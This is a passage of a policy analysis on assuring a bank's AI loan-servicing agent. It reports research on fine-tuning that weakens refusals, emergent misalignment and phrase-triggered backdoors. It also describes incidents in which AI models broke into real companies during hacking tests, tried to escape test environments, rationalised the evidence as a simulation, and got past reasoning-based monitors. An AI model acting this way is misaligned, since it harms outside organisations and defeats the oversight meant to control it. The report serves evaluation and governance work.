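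A bank would not train on harmful examples, so the other experiment is more relevant. It used Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and was not meant to make either model less safe. The rate of harmful responses still rose from about 5 percent to just under a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from almost nothing to about 16 percent for Llama-2.

A model's safety after fine-tuning also depends on which harmless examples a firm uses. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary datasets for the examples most likely to weaken a model's refusals. Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with more than 70 percent of harmful requests after training on 100 of these, compared with less than 20 percent after training on 100 random ones. The damaging examples, among which lists and mathematics questions were over-represented, would have given a compliance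 officer no reason to object.

These models are very old, and current ones may retain their safety training better. The experiments still show that safety training can be lost even when the new data are clean.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The 2023 experiments mostly made models comply with requests they should have refused. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as saying that AI should rule over people or giving a bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

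The comparison conditions are the most informative part of the study.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| No further training | None |
| 6,000 examples of secure code | None |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, with no explanation | About 20% |
| The same insecure code, where the user had asked for it for a security class | Almost none |

The last two rows used the same code and differed only in whether the answer deceived the user, so the flaws alone did not cause the effect. The researchers suggest that the training teaches the model something general about the kind of assistant that would produce such code, although the experiment doesn't prove this.

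The 20 percent figure has several limitations. The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they brought out the behaviour, and the rate was considerably lower on a wider set. Another language model graded the answers. The effect was weaker in an open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. However, the version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of up to about 50 percent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

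Other teams have reproduced the effect without code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used datasets of bad medical advice, reckless advice about sports and risky financial advice. Up to 40 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. If a bank's old letters often steered customers towards loans they could not afford, fine-tuning on them might likewise affect more than the model's advice about loans. This is speculation, because the experiments used almost entirely bad advice, while a bank's archive would be mixed.

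Researchers have also found countermeasures. A firm can mix general examples of good behaviour into the training data, or penalise the model for moving too far from its original answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested these and other methods in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Both helped, but they limited what the model could learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to the training examples an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, and removed it after training. This greatly reduced the spread to other topics, presumably for the same reason that the security-class examples were harmless. An OpenAI team led by Miles Wang found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model after bad training.

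A bank that fine-tunes through a developer's service can choose its examples and instructions but usually cannot change the training objective. It could use the first and third of these defences, but could use the penalty only if the developer offers it. A bank with downloaded weights could use all of them, but it also faces a risk from compression. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model may look harmless at full precision and behave differently once someone compresses it to run more cheaply.

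### Why compute is a poor proxy for changed behaviour

To cross the EU's one-third threshold with the 70-billion-parameter example model, a downstream firm would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens. The table compares this with the experiments, generously assuming 500 tokens per example and ten passes through the data. (The researchers used other models, so the comparison shows scale only.)

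| Training data | Tokens processed | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples (Qi and colleagues) | 50,000 | 100 million times |
| 100 selected harmless examples (He and colleagues) | 500,000 | 10 million times |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 30 million | About 170,000 times |
| 50,000 ordinary instructions (Qi and colleagues) | 250 million | 20,000 times |

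Even under the default threshold for an ordinary model whose compute is unknown, the largest of these would be about 300 times too small.

Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the content of the data determined the change in behaviour, and compute does not measure content. In Qi and colleagues' study, the ten harmful examples did far more damage than the 50,000 ordinary ones, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Betley and colleagues used the same number of examples for secure and insecure code and got opposite results, yet the two models would have fallen on the same side of any compute threshold.

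The European Commission has a good answer to this criticism, which is that the threshold determines who takes on a provider's duties and does not certify that smaller modifications are safe. Those duties include technical documentation and a copyright policy, neither of which would have revealed that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Imposing them on every firm that trains on a hundred examples would create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety. The Act separately regulates the finished system, so a firm that fine-tunes a model for a high-risk use must test the result however little compute it used.

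The defence works for hiring tools and credit scoring but leaves a gap for systems that are not high-risk, which may include the loan-servicing agent. The developer evaluated the model before it was fine-tuned. The bank is not the provider of the fine-tuned model, and the Act may require little more of it than telling customers they are dealing with AI. In that case, nobody has a duty under the Act to check whether fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. A separate duty to retest after any change to the weights would fix this without making the bank a model provider.

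### Safeguards that belong to a product

An assurance can also fail when the model is unchanged, if the safeguard was never part of the model. Training puts some safeguards into the weights. Others are filters on the developer's servers, which might not cover requests from business customers. Others, such as standing instructions, web search settings or a notice that sends users to an official source, exist only in the developer's own app. A firm that rents the model gets the safeguards in the weights and perhaps the server filters, but it has to build the app's safeguards itself.

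A test before the US midterm elections raised this question. For Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), researchers for the nonprofit asked seven AI services common voter questions, worded as in popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

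According to NPR's November report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of a nonprofit's test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, a company could read about Claude's election safeguards, build a voter-information service on the model and not get some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, but its usage figures come from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own product. A customer building on the developer interface would need to ask which of those safeguards apply there.

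If the nonprofit's comparison is right, the missing safeguards explain few of the errors. Either the safeguards were active on the web and did not help much, or they addressed something other than outdated deadlines. Both firms could also be partly right, since "comparable" overall error rates can result from different mistakes.

The test compared services, so it cannot isolate the effect of the safeguards. That would require asking the same questions of the same model version on the same day, through both the developer interface and the web product, and then switching web search and the standing instructions on and off one at a time. A model that answers from its training data may give last year's deadline only because nobody connected it to a search tool. That would be a fault in the service's configuration, and retraining the model would not be the obvious remedy.

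The case does show that a model's name does not adequately describe the system tested. An error rate for "Claude" is useful to a downstream firm only if it is published with the version, interface, tools and instructions used in the test. The same applies to favourable results. If a developer tests its model with all of its own product's safeguards in place, the bank should not assume that its own agent would do as well.

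### Retesting, change notices and contract terms

The most direct remedy is to test the model again after every modification. The bank's private tasks cover hardship cases, but the fine-tuning experiments found damage on subjects far from the training data. So the bank should add requests that its agent should never fulfil, such as revealing another customer's balance or obeying an instruction hidden in an attached document, and some ordinary questions unrelated to loans. It should run these tests before and after fine-tuning, so that it doesn't blame the training for faults the model already had.

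Large changes are cheap to detect. If fine-tuning left a model that complied with 16 percent of harmful requests, as it did with Llama-2, thirty independent test requests would expose at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.84³⁰ ≈ 0.995

If the rate were 1 percent, the bank would detect it only 26 percent of the time with 30 requests, so it would again need about 300.

Retesting can miss behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase, and adding more test requests does not solve this. Betley and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to produce insecure code only when such a phrase was present. Its answers to questions unrelated to coding were misaligned about half the time when the questions included the phrase, and almost never otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase would have passed the model. This matters most when a bank uses weights or training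 data from a source it has little reason to trust. Checking where they came from is then at least as important as testing the resulting model.

Change notices cover modifications that the bank doesn't make itself. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish a change log, but an entry may appear only after the change has taken effect, and six companies had no published versioning protocol. A useful notice would arrive early enough for the bank to run its tests. It would list the version being changed, the safety tests the developer has repeated, and any changes to the filters or default settings around the model. If a developer announces only new weights, it could change a filter that the bank's agent depends on without telling anyone.

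A bank can turn most of these remedies into contract terms.

| Problem | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| Test results describe another version or product | The developer supplies results for the version and interface the bank uses |
| The bank doesn't know where the safeguards are | The developer lists which are in the weights, which cover the developer interface and which exist only in its own products |
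| Changes arrive without warning | The developer gives notice of changes to weights, filters and default settings, with time to test |
| Fine-tuning may weaken refusals | The developer repeats its safety tests on the fine-tuned model and shares the results |
| The bank cannot calculate the EU threshold | The developer states its training compute, or confirms that the planned change is below the threshold |
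| The developer doesn't learn of failures | The bank reports serious failures, with customers' details removed |

The fourth term is reasonable when the developer runs the fine-tuning service, because it already has the model and the tests. Some of those tests cover dangerous abilities that a bank has neither the staff nor the permission to probe.

Contracts cannot supply evidence that doesn't exist. For example, if a developer has never measured how far its training data overlap with a benchmark, a bank that requires the figure by contract would learn only that the developer doesn't have it, unless the developer agrees to measure the overlap. A bank that has downloaded open weights usually has no one to notify it of changes. A bank that buys an agent from a workflow platform has no contract with the model's developer. The platform receives the change notice, so the bank's contract has to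 require the platform to pass it on, and to repeat its own tests with the agent's tools connected before switching models.

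## Is testing before release a safe and informative stage?

Retesting a model after every change helps only if the tests are sound. Lifecycle frameworks put testing between building and deployment, and reviewers approve a system largely on the results. This approach assumes that a failure during a test harms nobody outside it, and that the system will behave in use much as it did in the test. Both assumptions are unsafe for an agent, though they were safe for the scorecard. The bank tested the scorecard on old loans, so a bad estimate changed nobody's account, and a formula gives the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it.

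### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases over the next two months. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers Google's.

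Anthropic has published the most detailed account. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. In August, staff found a fourth, from January, while collecting records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
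|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Mostly described them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
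| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. TechSpot traces this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in customers' versions.

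Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, similarly argues that established security practice still decides the outcome in such cases. In September, Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

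The judgement depends partly on replays of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the hours of work before them, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. This is fairly good evidence that the task had biased how the model interpreted its surroundings, and that Anthropic was wrong in July to take the model's stated belief at face value.

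Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports sceptics' view that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's incidents would have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether the models are escaping on their own. The sceptics have a point about Anthropic's four cases, in which models instructed to attack something found an open connection, but OpenAI's agent did break out of its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model used it to take unauthorised actions. Closing the connection would have prevented incidents like Anthropic's four. Preventing a breakout like OpenAI's requires stronger isolation, and preventing what happened at the Institute requires limits on what a model may do while connected.

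A bank could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If staff accidentally connected the test version of the loan-servicing agent to the live refund tool, the agent might pay out real money for invented customers, and the testers would see only a successful test.

### Whether the EU's research exemption covers the incidents

The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of whether the AI Act applies to testing before release. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent formal requests for information after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin reports that the requests ask, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

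Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that the incidents happened during the kind of pre-release research and testing that the Act exempts. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental connection to the internet hardly fits that definition.

The best argument against exempting everything before release comes from the duties on models with systemic risk, which cover risks that may stem from the models' development as well as from their sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect under such an exemption. Stanciuc summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

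That argument is stronger for a model already on sale than for Anthropic's internal research model, because the duty applies to firms that put a model on the market and the research model was not for sale. A broad reading of the exemption would therefore leave outside the Act some of the riskiest tests, those of unreleased models with their safeguards off.

The Commission has not yet taken a formal position. Bloomberg's sources said the investigations expected in December could slip to January. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

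### Models used inside the developer

Developers also use unreleased models for internal work, such as writing code or running experiments, sometimes giving them access to the company's own systems. A framework that associates risk with deployment would still treat these models as in development because they have no customers. Anthropic describes its internal research model as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in ability, so an unreleased model is not necessarily weaker than a released one.

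The AI Act only partly covers internal use. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, treat a model as not on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. California's law covers internal use, but lets large developers decide how to reduce the risks. Anthropic says it now monitors nearly all internal use of agents after the fact, but this monitoring is voluntary.

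Models also take actions during training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 250 in every million, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by writing that the setting was simulated. The websites and applications in those episodes were mock-ups, so nobody was harmed, but a wrongly connected tool could have given some of the model's actions real consequences. A developer therefore needs containment during training as well as testing.

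### High scores and consistent answers

Even a perfectly contained test can misrepresent the system. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in families of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly.

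| How the answers counted | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One try at each question | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in several tries | 100% |
| Consistent success across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The leading models could therefore answer every kind of question in the set, but did not do so reliably. The gap was much wider for some other models, reaching 80 percentage points for the weakest. A reviewer who saw only the first row of the table might approve a system that fails on about one family of questions in seven.

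Those figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The loan-servicing agent mostly reads letters, so the bank has less reason to worry unless customers send photographs of payslips. The questions also needed only a single reply and no tools, whereas an agent has to get a series of steps right.

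Ordinary benchmarks can also misrepresent how good a model's work is. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own research and judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task.

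GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch's marking scheme, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a firm that chose by the index alone would have seen little difference. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. A test with one short correct answer would seldom expose these weaknesses.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons for the gap. Test designers often choose questions that separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people, and they favour work that is easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train their models for the benchmark. Epoch's study covers only a handful of tasks at one small organisation whose staff also set the standard. The ranking could easily be different for hardship letters, which is a reason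 for the bank to trust its private tasks over both Epoch's study and the index.

### When a model recognises the test

Models, like people, may behave differently when they know someone is watching. The usual worry is that a model will recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as models improve. It also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

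Models can also behave worse when they recognise that they are being tested. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of them, including a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Another set of scenarios used ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by breaking out of its test environment.

| Share of runs | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
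|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to break out during programming jobs | 59% | 15% | 0% |

In every hacking run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. The internet was in fact simulated this time, so the results cannot show whether the newer models would do the same to a system they took to be real. The rates are also probably too high, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

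Anthropic's researchers suggest why the models erred in the original incidents. Much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so it may treat a situation as simulated whenever the evidence is unclear. If so, whether a model classifies its situation as a test also affects its behavior after release.

The effect on a test result can be written as a weighted average:

observed rate of harm = s × a + (1 − s) × b

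Here s is the share of runs in which the model concludes that it is in a test, a is its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and b is its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The bank wants to know b. Suppose it runs the model 200 times and the model concludes that it is in a test in 95 percent of the runs. Only the other ten runs provide evidence about b. Even if all ten are clean, b could be as high as 26 percent under the rule for clean test cases, compared with 1.5 percent if all 200 had counted.

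The bank cannot reliably identify those ten runs either. It could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but models do not always write down what influences them. More realistic tests would help, and the bank's private tasks already draw on real cases. But a live connection, though more convincing than a sealed network with invented companies, is less safe because it can harm people outside the test.

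### What testing before release can still do

Developers still have reason to test models before release, because otherwise customers or attackers would be the first to find dangerous abilities. Testers also have to switch off some safeguards to learn what a model could do if those safeguards failed. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

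Tests are also useful for comparing models, even when the absolute scores are doubtful. The simulated incidents suggest that Mythos 5 was much more reckless than its successors, though they cannot give a trustworthy rate of harm for it. The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is as good as a professional's, has also separated models clearly. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index began. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

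A test result can also delay or restrict a release. *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development of Astra and limited its strongest cyber abilities to chosen partners after concluding that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold.

Developers must still decide how to respond when tests give only a small warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for stopping at legitimate obstacles and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

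The tests had detected a difference, but Anthropic treated it as safe to ignore because it was too small to be conclusive. A better rule would be to set the largest acceptable decline in advance and keep testing until the results show that the decline is smaller. The bank could apply the same rule when a new version of its agent writes clearer letters but makes slightly more unauthorised changes.

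### Controls on the test environment

The evidence is strongest for better containment, because it would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Before each run, ordinary software can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and cancel the run if it connects. Anthropic now also uses monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gets online. It now sets requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards, too.

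Clearer instructions would help somewhat. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 run with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite clearer signs that its target was real. This supports IMDA's preference for software limits over instructions. A model should also have a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, starting when its intended target became unreachable, but the exercise did not let it stop.

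### Staged access and monitoring after release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did this with Astra's cyber abilities, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview. Real users make requests that testers did not think of, and the model is less likely to treat these requests as a test because they come from actual use. But the first users are seldom typical. Early use by a security company, for example, will not show how the model treats a borrower in distress. Developers also cannot stage access to a model once they have published its weights.

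The bank can release its own agent in stages. Suppose it first sends the agent 1 percent of its 2,000 daily cases and has staff check every result. At 20 cases a day, it would need about 15 days without a serious error to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the serious error rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 150 such days, which is longer than Anthropic's 60-day notice period for retiring a model, so the bank might have to start again with a new version before it finished. It would do better to widen access sooner for reversible actions and still require a person's approval for the rest.

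Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss problems. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half.

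Removing the reasoning is not always better. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it was doing. A bank could therefore run its monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and have staff review anything either run flags.

### Reporting incidents during development

Outsiders learned of these incidents mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic is setting up a regular process with criteria for what it will publish and when, and has given METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. These are useful precedents, but they don't bind other developers. California's reporting duty might not apply to a break-in during a test, because the state defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk.

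A reporting duty for development would need a lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to a system outside the company. It would also need to require developers to search for incidents. Anthropic's earliest case happened in January, but the company did not find it until August and disclosed it in September. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first seven months of that delay.

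Fast reports will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's July report made stronger claims about what the models believed than the evidence supported, and the September assessment needed two factual corrections. Regulators could ask for a short notice within days, covering what happened and who was affected, and leave the explanation of the model's behaviour for a later report. The organisations whose systems the model entered need the notice quickly because they may have to secure those systems before anyone understands why the model attacked them.
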